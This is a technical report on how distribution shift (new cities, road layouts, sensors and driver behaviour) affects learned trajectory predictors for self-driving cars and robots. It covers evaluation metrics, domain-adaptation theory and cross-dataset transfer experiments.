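# Distribution shift and the reliability of learned motion prediction in autonomous robots

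## What a motion predictor does and what it means for its scenes to change

Motion prediction means forecasting where nearby people and vehicles will be over the next few seconds. In a self-driving car or mobile robot, it comes between perception, which turns camera, radar and lidar (laser-ranging) measurements into a list of tracked objects, and planning, which chooses the machine's own path. *Argoverse 2* (Wilson, Qi and colleagues, 2023) describes forecasts as the primary inputs to motion planning, so errors in them directly affect what the machine does next.

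Most forecasting methods now use neural networks that learn from recordings of real traffic or crowds. Such a network is called a motion predictor, or trajectory predictor, and the machine that makes and acts on the forecast is called the ego vehicle (or robot). The machine will encounter streets, seasons and people that the recordings don't cover. In *Unveiling Transferability in Trajectory Prediction via Latent Scene Embeddings*, Westny, Axelsson and colleagues (2026) compared 24 collections of such recordings. They attribute predictors' frequent failures outside their training collection to differences in scene layout, behaviour and sensing.

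### From tracked positions to a decision

A car is waiting to turn left across oncoming traffic without a green arrow. *Large Scale Interactive Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Driving* (Ettinger, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) lists such unprotected turns, along with merges and lane changes, among the critical situations for prediction. In this example, one oncoming car is 45 m from the point where the two paths cross and is travelling at 12 m/s. The waiting car's perception system has updated the oncoming car's position ten times a second. The predictor receives this short track, the tracks of everyone else nearby, and a map of the lanes and how they connect.

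The predictor returns six possible paths, or modes, for the oncoming car, each with a probability. In this invented example, the car might go straight at a steady speed (50%), go straight and accelerate (10%), go straight but slow down (15%), turn right (12%), turn left out of the way (8%) or stop short of the junction (5%).

At a steady 12 m/s, the oncoming car reaches the crossing point in 3.75 seconds. If the ego vehicle needs four seconds to clear that point, the steady and accelerating modes both end in conflict. Together they have a 60% probability, so the planner keeps the ego vehicle waiting. A fraction of a second later, perception supplies new positions and the calculation runs again. If the oncoming car brakes and begins to turn left, the predictor will shift probability to that mode and the ego vehicle can go.

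The choice depends on the probabilities as much as on the shapes of the paths. A predictor trained on drivers who often brake for a waiting car might put most of its probability on braking. That forecast could be sound in the training city but dangerous where drivers hold their speed.

A planner needs more than a single best guess, because the same few seconds of motion can precede a turn, a stop or neither. Chang, Lambert and colleagues (2019) give this reason in *Argoverse* for scoring several plausible outcomes instead of only the most likely one. Ettinger and colleagues also argue for joint prediction, which forecasts how two or more agents will move together, since whether one car pulls out depends on whether the other slows. A delivery robot in a station hall faces the same problem with less information, because there are no lanes to suggest where people will go and a walker can stop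 or turn within a step.

### The task written formally, and its scores

A scenario is one recorded stretch of traffic or crowd motion, which researchers split into an observed history and a future. This report uses notation close to that of *CONTROLLEDSHIFTS* (Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues, 2026). The input x contains the histories of all agents in view, the map if there is one, and a label identifying the agent to predict. The output y is that agent's future path. Training fits a distribution p(y | x), the probability of each future given the input. The predictor condenses this distribution into K modes, often six, with probabilities that sum to one. The rest of the recording shows where the agent went, so nobody has to label the futures by hand.

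Let y(t) be the recorded position at future time step t, T the last step, and ŷₖ(t) the position in mode k. The usual scores are then:

- minADE, the minimum average displacement error: minₖ (1/T) Σₜ ‖ŷₖ(t) − y(t)‖. It is the average distance in metres between the recorded path and the closest mode. Chang and colleagues use a variant that picks the mode with the best end point and averages the distance along that one.
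- minFDE, the minimum final displacement error: minₖ ‖ŷₖ(T) − y(T)‖, the same comparison at the last step only.
- BrierFDE: minFDE + (1 − p)², where p is the probability of the mode with the closest end point. The added term penalises low confidence in the mode that turned out best.
- Miss rate: the share of cases in which no mode comes close enough to the recorded path. Wilson and colleagues set the limit at 2 m from the recorded end point. Ettinger and colleagues let it vary with speed and time ahead, and set separate limits along and across the direction of travel.
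- Prediction collision rate: the share of cases in which a predicted path runs into the recorded path of another agent. Navarro and colleagues count an approach within 0.25 m. The rate measures faults in forecasts; it does not count crashes.

An example with three modes shows which predictions score well on these metrics. Suppose the oncoming car actually drove straight and after four seconds was 48 m ahead of its starting point, at (48, 0).

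| Mode | Probability | Predicted end point (m ahead, m to the left) | Distance from (48, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brakes and stops | 0.60 | (30, 0) | 18 m |
| Turns left | 0.30 | (36, 9) | 15 m |
| Drives straight on | 0.10 | (46.8, 0.9) | 1.5 m |

The minFDE is the smallest of the three distances, 1.5 m. With a limit of 2 m, the case does not count as a miss, and the BrierFDE is 1.5 + (1 − 0.10)² = 2.31. These scores are respectable even though 90% of the probability lay on futures in which the car never reached the crossing point. A planner that relied on those futures would have pulled out in front of the car. The Brier term penalises the low probability given to the closest mode, but it adds at most 1 to the score, however far away the favoured mode ends.

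Both teams that built the large driving datasets knew of this weakness. Chang and colleagues note that a model that predicts one good path and four bad ones gets the same score as a model that predicts five good ones. Ettinger and colleagues found that minADE keeps improving as a model is allowed to predict more paths, regardless of the confidence it assigns them.

A predictor can also be more accurate in metres but worse at avoiding collisions. On a random split of driving data, Navarro and colleagues compared Wayformer, a large predictor that takes in the map and the other agents, with a small network that received only the ego vehicle's own track. Wayformer had a lower minFDE (2.3 m against 10.7 m) but a higher prediction collision rate (6.1% against 4.6%). Weng (2026), in *A Layered Foundation for Reliable Trajectory Forecasting*, reports a related gap. Performance was about twice as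 bad when scored on one consistent future for all agents together as when scored on each agent's best mode separately.

Errors in metres also can't be compared directly across kinds of agent. Wilson and colleagues tested a simple baseline that looks up the most similar past tracks, and its minFDE was 1.31 m for pedestrians and 5.87 m for vehicles. The error is smaller for pedestrians because they move slowly, but the team warns that a small error about a person can matter more than a large one about a car.

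### Covariate shift and conditional shift

A collection of scenarios can be treated as a sample from a joint distribution p(x, y) = p(x) · p(y | x), where p(x) is how often each input x occurs and p(y | x) is how likely each future y is given that input. Distribution shift is any difference between the joint distribution in training and the one in testing or use. Scenarios drawn from the training distribution are in-distribution, and all others are out-of-distribution.

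Under covariate shift, p(x) changes but p(y | x) stays the same. For example, a predictor trained on right-angled junctions may encounter roundabouts, where drivers behave as they would have if the training fleet had gone there. Similarly, a robot trained on a quiet pavement and moved to a crowded concourse sees many more close encounters between pedestrians, but two people approaching each other at a given distance and speed sidestep as they did before.

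Under conditional shift, p(y | x) itself changes. In the left-turn example above, the same track towards the same junction ends in braking more often in one city than in another. Similarly, pedestrians who meet head-on might mostly step to their right in one place and to their left in another. A robot that observes identical approaches in both places should forecast different futures, but nothing in its input distinguishes the two.

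Whether a shift is covariate or conditional can depend on what the input contains. Suppose a predictor trained in a country that drives on the right is used in one that drives on the left. If its map marks the direction of every lane, much of the change appears in x and the shift is largely covariate. Without a map, the same approach to a junction leads to different paths, so the shift is conditional. Most real moves involve some of both. A measured rise in error is also ambiguous because it mixes transfer loss, the extra error that training on the new kind of scenario would have avoided, with a difficulty difference, which arises because the new scenarios are harder or easier for any model.

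### What can change

Place and road layout are the most obvious things that can change. Wilson and colleagues point out that Miami's streets mostly follow a north-south and east-west grid, while Pittsburgh's mostly do not. Moving to another country changes the layout, the rules and the drivers at once. *COTTA* (2026) studies QCNet, a predictor trained on US recordings, on Korean roads.

Weather and sensing affect the predictor indirectly, because it usually receives tracks rather than images. Rain or darkness therefore appears as noisier positions, gaps and late detections. Drivers and pedestrians may also move differently in the wet, which would add a conditional shift to the covariate one. Even in fine weather, live tracks will tend to be rougher than the tracks a predictor learned from. Ettinger and colleagues produced their tracks with offline software that uses the whole recording, including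 the moments after the one it is labelling, and a car on the road doesn't have that later data.

The mix and density of agents also vary. In Wilson and colleagues' data, motorcycles and mopeds appear 15 times as often in Miami as in Detroit. In Ettinger and colleagues' data, 57% of scenes contain a pedestrian but only 16% contain a cyclist, so a district full of bicycles would be a change even within the same country.

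Conditional shift usually comes from differences in how people drive and walk, such as how small a gap they accept, how readily they yield and how closely they follow. These differences are mostly not visible in a map.

Rare manoeuvres may be almost absent from the training data even if they occur in the training city, because most vehicles at most moments are parked or driving straight at a constant speed. Weng argues that current datasets systematically under-represent rare, safety-critical behaviour, and built a virtual-reality system, JaywalkerVR, to collect data on dangerous encounters between pedestrians and cars.

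The last source of change is the robot's own influence, which a fixed recording cannot capture. If the waiting car creeps forward, the oncoming driver may brake; if it hesitates, a pedestrian may cross in front of the car. A new planner therefore changes the futures that its predictor has to forecast. Open-loop testing scores forecasts against the recording, where everyone reacted to what the recording vehicle did. Only closed-loop testing, in which the robot acts and the scene changes in response, includes this influence.

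### The recordings behind most of the evidence

Six collections recur throughout the literature:

- The Waymo Open Motion Dataset comes from the self-driving cars of Waymo in six US cities. Ettinger and colleagues searched a far larger archive for interactions and released over 100,000 segments of 20 seconds. As *MotionLM* (2023) describes the task, a model sees one second and forecasts the next eight.
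- Argoverse 1 comes from the fleet of Argo AI, a self-driving company, in Pittsburgh and Miami. It has 324,557 sequences, each with two seconds of history and three of future.
- Argoverse 2, from the same company, covers Austin, Detroit, Miami, Palo Alto, Pittsburgh and Washington. Its 250,000 scenarios have five seconds of history and six of future.
- nuScenes is the work of the company nuTonomy, which drove two small electric cars with identical sensors in Boston and Singapore. Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues (2019), in *nuScenes*, selected 1,000 scenes of 20 seconds by hand; 19.4% of the annotated frames show rain and 11.6% show night.
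- INTERACTION consists of drone footage that Wei Zhan and colleagues collected in the United States, China, Germany and Bulgaria, at a small number of chosen sites such as roundabouts.
- ETH/UCY joins two sets of pedestrian recordings from cameras, ETH in Switzerland and UCY in Cyprus. It has five parts and no maps.

The pedestrian data are thin by comparison. Westny and colleagues list roughly 20,000 samples for all of ETH/UCY and 576,000 for Waymo's dataset alone.

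### Why an official test set says little about shift

Each of the large driving benchmarks withholds part of its data for testing. This guards against models that memorise their training scenarios and lets competitors compare results fairly, but it does not test a model under new conditions. Yao, Goehring and Reichardt (2025) point out in *Beyond In-Distribution Performance* that withheld scenarios share the training data's sensors, map format, processing, geography and selection rules, and therefore class such tests as in-distribution.

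Argoverse and nuScenes evaluate motion predictors in the same cities that supply their training data. Argoverse 1 takes its test sequences from parts of Pittsburgh and Miami that the training set leaves out, but the same fleet recorded both. Argoverse 2 divides its scenarios at random, and Wilson and colleagues acknowledge that many of them may take place at the same intersection. In nuScenes, Singapore supplies 39% of the training samples for prediction and 43% of the validation samples, according to counts in *Uncertainty-Aware Trajectory Prediction via Rule-Regularized Heteroscedastic Deep Classification* (2025). A model trained on both cities has never had to cope with an unfamiliar one, so the two-city mix does not support that paper's claim that models will generalise well to different regions.

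Navarro and colleagues found that a split of this kind reveals little. They divided about 45,000 Waymo scenarios uniformly, trained five predictors and compared their errors on two portions that the models had not trained on. The average minFDE differed by 0.6%. When they instead held out scenarios of a particular kind from the same data, the average gap was between 11% and 21%.

A scene is "in-distribution" when it resembles those in the training dataset, which may not represent ordinary driving because its scenes were selected. To build Argoverse 1, Chang and colleagues searched 1,006 hours of driving and kept sequences from the 320 hours in which vehicles turned, changed lanes, crossed intersections or moved through dense traffic. The Waymo and Argoverse 2 teams also favoured eventful scenes. An uneventful drive through Pittsburgh in the same car that collected the data would therefore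 differ in distribution from the predictor's training data.

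## Theory: why a predictor's error rises on unfamiliar scenes

A measured rise in error on unfamiliar scenes combines transfer loss, which comes from training the predictor elsewhere, with any difference in how hard the scenes are to predict. The remedy depends on which is larger. Training data from the new place can reduce transfer loss, but it cannot remove the error caused by pedestrians who move erratically.

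### Splitting a measured gap

Let P be the distribution of training scenarios and Q the distribution of test scenarios. Let R_P(f) be the average error of a predictor f on scenarios from P, and R_Q(f) its average error on scenarios from Q. The error can be minADE, minFDE or any other score for which lower is better. Let f_P be the predictor that a training procedure produces from P, and f_Q the one the same procedure produces from Q.

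The gap that benchmarks usually report is R_Q(f_P) − R_P(f_P). Subtracting R_Q(f_Q) and adding it back leaves the gap unchanged but divides it into two parts:

R_Q(f_P) − R_P(f_P) = [R_Q(f_P) − R_Q(f_Q)] + [R_Q(f_Q) − R_P(f_P)]

The left bracket is the transfer loss. It compares two models on the same test scenarios, where only one model was trained on scenarios of that kind. The right bracket is the difficulty difference, which compares the models when each is tested on the kind of scenarios it was trained on. It is negative when the new scenarios are easier, and can then hide a large transfer loss.

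Separating the two parts requires training a second model on data from Q, which most benchmarks don't do. Ye, Zhou and Wang (2023), in *Improving the Generalizability of Trajectory Prediction Models with Frenét-Based Domain Normalization*, sorted Argoverse 1 into ten clusters, largely by lane geometry. They trained predictors on seven clusters and tested them on the other three, but trained no model on those three, so the rise in error they report combines both parts. Westny and colleagues trained one model per dataset and tested it on every other dataset, 552 pairs in all. Their transfer score is the raw error on the target dataset, so a target full of fast vehicles would score poorly with almost any training dataset. The ratio of the two datasets' mean speeds alone has a rank correlation of 0.624 with that score.

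Yao and colleagues trained the same predictors on Argoverse 2 and on Waymo's data and tested each on the other dataset. They discuss only the total change in error, but their results allow transfer loss to be separated from differences in scenario difficulty. One predictor, EP-Q, is a small network that represents paths as polynomials. After training on Argoverse 2, its single most probable path had an average error of 1.161 m there and 1.139 m on Waymo, so it appeared to lose nothing. But an EP-Q trained on Waymo had an error of only 0.821 m on Waymo. The transfer loss is therefore 1.139 − 0.821 = 0.318 m, which the total change doesn't show because Waymo's scenarios are easier. The table gives the same calculation for other cases, in metres.

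| Predictor and score | Trained on → tested on | Reported gap | Transfer loss | Difficulty difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EP-Q, average error of top path | Argoverse 2 → Waymo | −0.022 | +0.318 | −0.340 |
| EP-Q, average error of top path | Waymo → Argoverse 2 | +0.643 | +0.303 | +0.340 |
| EP-Q, minADE over six modes | Waymo → Argoverse 2 | +0.252 | +0.120 | +0.132 |
| QCNet, minADE over six modes | Waymo → Argoverse 2 | +0.351 | +0.295 | +0.056 |

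Yao and colleagues had expected the larger Waymo dataset to produce more robust models, so the difference between −0.022 and +0.643 surprised them. Most of that difference disappears after the split, with EP-Q's transfer loss at about 0.3 m in both directions.

These figures are rough. The difference in difficulty also includes the effect of training-set size, because the Waymo models were trained on 472,235 scenarios and the Argoverse 2 models on 199,908. The Argoverse 2 models came from an earlier study that used a different forecast length. The team also had to trim QCNet's inputs to fit in memory when training it on Waymo, which may account for some of its transfer loss.

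### A bound on error in a new domain

Learning theory offers an upper limit on how badly a model can do after a shift. The best-known version comes from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. It concerns classifiers with two possible answers, such as "the oncoming car will yield" and "it will not". Let H be the set of classifiers that a training procedure can choose from, and ε_P(h) and ε_Q(h) the error rates of a classifier h in the old and new domains. With probability at least 1 − δ, every h in H satisfies

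ε_Q(h) ≤ ε_P(h) + ½ d̂(P, Q) + 4√[(2v log(2m) + log(2/δ)) / m] + λ

The terms on the right are:

- ε_P(h), the error rate in the training domain.
- ½ d̂(P, Q), half the measured divergence between the two sets of inputs. For any pair of classifiers in H, count how often they disagree on inputs from P and how often on inputs from Q. The largest difference between those two rates, over all pairs, is half the divergence. Estimating it takes inputs from both domains but no recorded outcomes.
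- The square root, an allowance for sampling error. Here m is the number of inputs sampled from each domain and v is the VC dimension of H, the largest number of points that H can label in every possible way.
- λ, the lowest combined error, ε_P + ε_Q, that any single classifier in H achieves across both domains.

To prove the bound, let h* be the classifier that achieves λ. On Q, the error of h is at most the error of h* plus the rate at which h and h* disagree. That rate exceeds their disagreement on P by at most half the divergence. Their disagreement on P is at most the sum of their error rates on P. Combining these inequalities and allowing for sampling error gives the result.

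According to *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020), all the results in this family include the training-domain error and a divergence between inputs, but even zero divergence may not be enough for adaptation. *An introduction to domain adaptation and transfer learning* (2018) reports that the divergence and the joint error also limit how much worse a transferred classifier performs than the best classifier for the new domain. That difference is close to the transfer loss defined above.

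The bound is far too loose to certify a motion predictor. An error rate cannot exceed 1, so a bound above 1 is vacuous. With half a million unlabelled scenarios from each domain, the sampling term alone passes 1 once the VC dimension exceeds about 1,100. A network's VC dimension generally grows with its number of parameters, and QCNet has about 7.6 million. The same problem occurs with image classifiers. In *Practicality of generalization guarantees for unsupervised domain adaptation with neural networks*, Breitholtz and Johansson (2023) evaluated the existing bounds they judged most promising and found them all vacuous. The sampling terms caused much of the looseness.

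The divergence term can remain large even with more data, because it depends on the worst pair of classifiers in H, even if they barely resemble the predictor in use. Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, point out that the term reaches its maximum whenever such a pair can distinguish the two domains perfectly. Maps from different suppliers might make the domains easy to distinguish even where people drive identically. The divergence is also the same in both directions, although training on a varied dataset often prepares a model for a narrow one better than the reverse.

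λ raises a different difficulty, since nobody can calculate it without recorded outcomes from the new domain. Once those exist, measuring the predictor's error directly is simpler. Finally, the proof doesn't carry over to best-of-six scores. It relies on the triangle inequality, by which two forecasts that both agree with a third must agree with each other. A forecast that contains both a left and a right turn has zero minFDE against either, yet the two turns end far apart.

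Rosenfeld and Garg replace the worst pair with a test of the model in use. They train a second classifier, the critic, to agree with that model on training inputs and disagree with it as much as possible on new ones. If the model's error rises between training and new inputs by no more than its disagreement with the critic does, that disagreement can be used to bound the error on new inputs. Across 11 image benchmarks, the bound held in 99% of cases when training had not forced the two domains to look alike. Four earlier methods, which estimate the error without bounding it, underestimated it in 70% to 88% of cases. However, Marchant, Cullen and Liu (2025) proved in *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* that maximising the existing stand-in losses for this kind of disagreement can fail to maximise the disagreement itself, and they proposed a corrected loss.

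Assuming pure covariate shift is not enough to restore the guarantees. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) gives a counterexample that can be adapted to traffic. Suppose every car in the training city approaches at an odd number of centimetres per second and brakes, while every car in the new city approaches at an even number and drives on. No speed occurs in both cities, so no speed leads to different behaviour in the two cities, and the shift counts as covariate. The speeds are spread almost identically, and a simple rule predicts each city perfectly. Yet the rule learned in the training city is wrong about practically every car in the new one. The example is contrived, but recorded tracks also almost never match exactly, so covariate shift is reassuring only if similar inputs lead to similar futures.

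### Where the extra error comes from

The bound does not describe how the predictor works internally. Several mechanisms within the predictor can cause transfer loss, and more than one can act on the same scene.

The simplest cause is extrapolation from sparse training data. Training reduces the average error over the training distribution P, so rare kinds of scene have almost no influence on the result. Suppose roundabouts make up 0.1% of the training scenarios. With so few examples, the network's output at a roundabout depends largely on its architecture and on what it learned from other roads. If its error is 8 m at roundabouts and 2 m elsewhere, its average error in the training city is 2.006 m, almost the same as if there were no roundabouts. In a town where 20% of scenarios involve roundabouts, the average rises to 3.2 m.

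Thin coverage also explains why models can transfer better from one dataset to another than in the reverse direction. Westny and colleagues trained a network to place the scenarios of all 24 datasets in a common space, then scored how poorly each dataset covers another, with higher scores meaning poorer coverage. Waymo's coverage of nuScenes scored 358, while nuScenes' coverage of Waymo scored 36,602. They cite earlier studies in which models transferred better from the large driving datasets to nuScenes than the other way around. Pedestrian recordings lay far from most of the vehicle datasets, so driving data would probably help little with predictions for a robot in a concourse.

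A predictor may also rely on cues that happen to correlate with future motion in the training data. In a hypothetical city, delivery vans park at corners near a market, and most cars that pass them turn towards it. The presence or absence of vans correctly predicts whether a car will turn in 90% of cases, and the car's own braking does so in 80%. A model limited to one cue would learn to use the vans. In another city, where the vans are right half the time and braking is still right 80% of the time, that model's error rate would rise from 10% to 50%, while a model that used braking would have an error rate of 20%. Testing in the first city would not reveal this weakness, because using the vans also gives the lower error rate there. Experiments that alter one input at a time can test whether real predictors depend on agents that should not matter.

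The way a model represents space can also tie it to one dataset. A car that follows its lane at 10 m/s for three seconds ends 30 m ahead on a straight road, but about 20 m ahead and 18.6 m to the left on a left-hand bend with a radius of 20 m. Although the car follows its lane at the same speed both times, a network that uses ordinary x and y coordinates has to learn two different paths, and a third for the next radius. Ye and colleagues argue that models therefore memorise the map features of their training domain. They propose using Frenét coordinates instead, which give distance along the lane's centreline and offset from it, so the car ends at (30, 0) in both cases. The conversion needs a reference lane, which they choose by comparing the car's past track with nearby centrelines. At a fork the past track may fit two lanes equally well, and a pedestrian in a public square has no lane.

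Map formats and recording lengths also differ between datasets. Yao and colleagues had to remove lane boundaries inside junctions and the labels that mark junction lanes from Argoverse 2 before comparing it with Waymo's data, because Waymo's maps lack them. A network that had learned to rely on those labels would be missing an input on such a map, even if the streets were identical.

Some predictors choose among preset goal points, typically found by grouping the end points of training paths. If the furthest point is based on city traffic moving at 14 m/s, it lies 112 m ahead, which is how far a car travels in eight seconds at that speed. A car moving at 20 m/s travels 160 m in that time, so the predictor's best forecast is 48 m short unless the network can correct the preset point.

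Training a predictor to minimise average error can leave out rare manoeuvres, which raises its error wherever they are more common, even if the inputs look familiar. A predictor with six modes can represent only six possible futures. Suppose 0.5% of cars at a junction make a U-turn, and a mode for it would reduce the error in those cases by 20 m, an average gain of 0.1 m. Using that mode to distinguish fast from slow driving straight ahead might save 0.3 m in 60% of cases, an average of 0.18 m. Training to minimise the error of the best of the six predictions therefore leaves the U-turn out. In a district where 5% of cars make U-turns, the missing mode adds an average of 1 m to the error, although the cars' approaches look the same as before. Averaging also causes errors in models that output a single path, because the average of a left turn and a right turn is a path straight ahead that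 nobody takes.

The remaining mechanism is an unobserved cause. Let u be something that affects the future but is missing from the input, such as the colour of a traffic signal, a local custom or a pedestrian's destination. Then

p(y | x) = Σᵤ p(y | x, u) · p(u | x)

The predictor learns only p(y | x), without the hidden condition u. If u becomes more or less common, p(y | x) changes even though people respond to each u exactly as before, so the change looks like a conditional shift. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) lists unrecorded factors among the causes of conditional shift, along with changes in measurement error and behaviour. As with lane directions on a map, adding u to the input would turn the change into a covariate shift, which a model could handle if it had seen every value of u often enough. The robot's own behaviour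 can also be a hidden cause.

### Drivers who yield less often

In the earlier example of the car waiting to turn left, suppose patient oncoming drivers always yield and hurried ones never do, and nothing in their approach reveals which kind they are. Patient drivers make up 90% of oncoming drivers in the training city but 40% in the new city. Approaches look the same in both cities, so the predictor still gives yielding a probability of 90% in the new one.

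Log loss, the negative natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened, measures the damage. In the training city its average is

−0.9 ln 0.9 − 0.1 ln 0.1 ≈ 0.33

In the new city the same forecasts meet different frequencies:

−0.4 ln 0.9 − 0.6 ln 0.1 ≈ 1.42

A model trained in the new city would forecast 40%, and its loss would be −0.4 ln 0.4 − 0.6 ln 0.6 ≈ 0.67. No model can do better without more information about the drivers, so 0.67 of the 1.42 is unavoidable. Of the 1.10 rise in loss, 0.75 is transfer loss and 0.35 is a difficulty difference, because a 40/60 split is harder to predict than a 90/10 split.

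The same forecasts can also be scored in metres. This example assumes that the predictor has one mode for yielding and one for driving on, and that each mode ends 1 m from the recorded path when its outcome occurs.

| | Training city | New city, old predictor | New city, predictor trained there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers who do not yield | 10% | 60% | 60% |
| Forecast chance of not yielding | 10% | 10% | 60% |
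| Log loss | 0.33 | 1.42 | 0.67 |
| minFDE | 1.00 m | 1.00 m | 1.00 m |
| Miss rate (2 m limit) | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| BrierFDE | 1.09 | 1.49 | 1.24 |

The minFDE and the miss rate don't change, because some mode always matches what the car did. If the mode for driving on were less accurate than the one for yielding, minFDE would rise in the new city, but because of the shape of the predicted path, not the mistaken probability. Of the three distance-based scores, only BrierFDE penalizes that mistake.

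In the new city, the planner underestimates by a factor of six the chance that an oncoming car will not yield. If it pulls out whenever the forecast chance is below 15%, it will pull out in both cities, and the oncoming driver will fail to yield 10% of the time in the training city and 60% of the time in the new one. Best-of-six metrics can therefore hide a conditional shift that matters for safety. The same arithmetic applies to a robot that expects 90% of approaching walkers to step to their right in a place where 40% do.

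Comparing inputs would not reveal the problem either. The approaches are the same in both cities, so the divergence in the adaptation bound is zero, and the bound holds only because of λ. The best single answer for both cities is "yields", which is wrong 10% of the time in the original city and 60% in the new one. That makes λ 0.7 and limits the error in the new city to 0.1 + 0.7 = 0.8, or 80%, before the sampling term. Rosenfeld and Garg's critic would do worse. Because the inputs are identical, it cannot disagree with the model more in one city than in the other, so apart from its sampling allowance it would put the limit at 10%, when the true error is 60%. Their assumption about the true outcomes fails here, and unlabelled inputs cannot reveal this.

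Pooling the data doesn't solve the problem by itself. A model trained on equal numbers of scenarios from both cities, with nothing to indicate which city each came from, would forecast yielding at 65%. Its log loss would be 0.80 in the new city and 0.49 in the old one, against 0.67 and 0.33 for models trained separately. To do better, the pooled model needs either recent local outcomes or an input that distinguishes the cities. Outcomes are easy to collect in motion prediction because the car either yields or doesn't within a few seconds. Over 20 approaches in the new city, the old predictor would forecast 18 yields, but on average only eight drivers would yield.

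### Which mechanism dominates

Theory can show that each of these mechanisms is possible, but it cannot establish which one causes most of the transfer loss in real predictors. Sparse training data, coordinates that suit straight roads, missing goal points and different rules about who gives way all raise the same error measure, so any of them could explain a large error at foreign roundabouts.

Statistical methods can separate changes in inputs from changes in how outcomes depend on them. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) describes the usual way to divide the change in average loss into two parts. The first is the change that the new inputs would cause if outcomes still followed the old pattern, and the second is the further change caused by the new pattern. Cai and colleagues observe that comparing the patterns makes sense only for inputs that occur in both domains. They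 therefore train a classifier to tell the domains apart and give most weight to cases it cannot assign to either one. They measure the effect of the changed pattern on these shared inputs. They attribute the rest of the gap to familiar but harder inputs that have become more common, and to inputs that training rarely or never included.

This division does not correspond to the split into transfer loss and difficulty difference. The yielding example is entirely a change in outcomes, but it contributes to both.

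Methods that require overlapping inputs are hard to apply to motion data. If map format or track noise reveals which dataset a scenario came from, the datasets share almost no inputs. Reducing each scenario to a few features restores the overlap, but whatever those features omit becomes an unobserved cause and can show up as a conditional shift. *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies* (2024) also assumes overlapping inputs, and leaves direct analysis of unstructured data such as images and text to future work.

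Yao and colleagues offer two possible explanations for why their Waymo-trained models did so poorly on Argoverse 2. The first is that lengthening Waymo's history from 1.1 to 5 seconds moved many of the difficult manoeuvres out of the part to be predicted, so the models trained on an easier task. The second is that Waymo's tracks are cleaner, which left the models unprepared for noise. Both explanations fit the results, and the team proposes experiments with known noise levels to test them.

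## Tests on other datasets, cities and sensors

The most direct test of distribution shift is to train a predictor on one dataset and run it unchanged on another, which researchers call zero-shot transfer. With several datasets, the results form a matrix with a row for each training dataset and a column for each test dataset. The diagonal contains the ordinary results, where each model is tested on held-out scenarios from the same dataset it was trained on.

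Such a matrix can separate transfer loss from a difference in difficulty. All entries in a column come from the same test scenarios, so subtracting the diagonal entry from any other entry in its column gives the transfer loss. Comparing entries along a row gives only the two combined.

### Three datasets and three predictors

In *UniTraj*, Feng, Bahari and colleagues (2024) trained three predictors on each of nuScenes, Argoverse 2 and Waymo's dataset, then tested each trained model on all three datasets. They converted the datasets to one format, and every model predicted six seconds of vehicle motion from two seconds of history. The predictors were AutoBot, with 1.5 million parameters; Wayformer, with 16.5 million; and MTR, which starts from preset goal points and has 60.1 million. The table gives MTR's BrierFDE.

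| Trained on (scenarios) | Tested on nuScenes | Tested on Argoverse 2 | Tested on Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|
| nuScenes (32,000) | 2.86 | 4.50 | 7.38 |
| Argoverse 2 (180,000) | 3.72 | 2.08 | 4.68 |
| Waymo (1.8 million) | 3.10 | 3.63 | 2.13 |
| All three | 2.27 | 1.99 | 2.13 |

The drop in performance when models are transferred between datasets is very uneven. On Waymo's scenarios, the model trained on nuScenes did 5.25 worse than the model trained on Waymo. On nuScenes' scenarios, the model trained on Waymo did only 0.24 worse than the one trained on nuScenes. For the other two predictors, too, Waymo was the best dataset to transfer from and nuScenes the worst.

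However, the loss of 0.24 understates how far the Waymo-trained model fell short of what its design can achieve, because the comparison model had only 32,000 training scenarios. A model of the same design trained on all three datasets reached 2.27 on nuScenes, which was 0.83 better than the Waymo-trained model.

Size explains part of Waymo's advantage. When Feng and colleagues retrained AutoBot on 30,000 scenarios from each dataset, its loss from Waymo to nuScenes rose from 0.37 to 1.04. The loss from nuScenes to Waymo was still 3.66, so size cannot explain all of the advantage. Waymo's data are also more varied, with about twice the share of turns and fewer paths that are easy to extrapolate. The predictions of a Kalman filter, which here projects the past motion forward, ended within 10 m of the recorded end point in about 24% of Waymo's cases, compared with 42% for nuScenes and 46% for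 Argoverse 2.

Pooling the three datasets helped most where a dataset was small. It lowered MTR's error by 0.59 on nuScenes and 0.09 on Argoverse 2, but did not change it on Waymo. The pooled MTR ranked first on the public nuScenes leaderboard. AutoBot gained less and became slightly worse on Argoverse 2. Feng and colleagues attribute this to the model's small capacity.

On nuScenes, pooling helped mainly with rare manoeuvres. MTR's error fell from 8.13 to 2.98 on right U-turns and from 4.85 to 2.82 on left turns, but only from 2.58 to 2.31 on straight paths. This is consistent with sparse training data causing much of the original error. In the hardest cases, where extrapolation missed by 50 to 100 m, pooling made almost no difference (4.25 against 4.20).

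The pooled models were trained on data from all three test datasets, so every test was in-distribution. The results therefore don't show that a model trained on data from many places will work in a new one. Testing that would have required a fourth dataset, withheld from training.

### Twenty-four datasets

Three datasets give only six transfers from one dataset to another, too few to establish what makes a transfer succeed. Westny and colleagues compared 24 datasets, counting each of the five parts of ETH/UCY as one, which gives 552 transfers. The datasets cover city streets, motorways and pedestrian areas. Some were recorded from cars, and the others from drones or fixed cameras.

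The team resampled all the recordings to ten positions a second and trained a QCNet on each dataset. To reduce the computation, they cut the network from 7.66 million parameters to 1.35 million. In early trials, the small version had followed the same trends as the full one. They scored the forecasts by minADE over six modes and limited them to three seconds, because some of the datasets don't allow longer ones. Three seconds is short for a planner, since the oncoming car in the earlier left-turn example needed 3.75 seconds to reach the crossing point.

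Models trained on city streets did poorly on motorways, and worse than models trained on motorways did on city streets. Waymo's dataset was among the hardest to predict for models trained elsewhere, and only those trained on Argoverse 1 or Lyft's recordings came reasonably close. Waymo's dataset was also one of the best to train on.

The larger aim was to predict these results without training a QCNet for every dataset, using the coverage scores mentioned earlier. The first stage places the datasets in a common space:

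1. An encoder network reads every agent's past positions, velocities and headings, exchanges information between nearby agents, and adds the lanes where a map exists. It condenses each agent into a vector of 32 numbers, scaled to length one.
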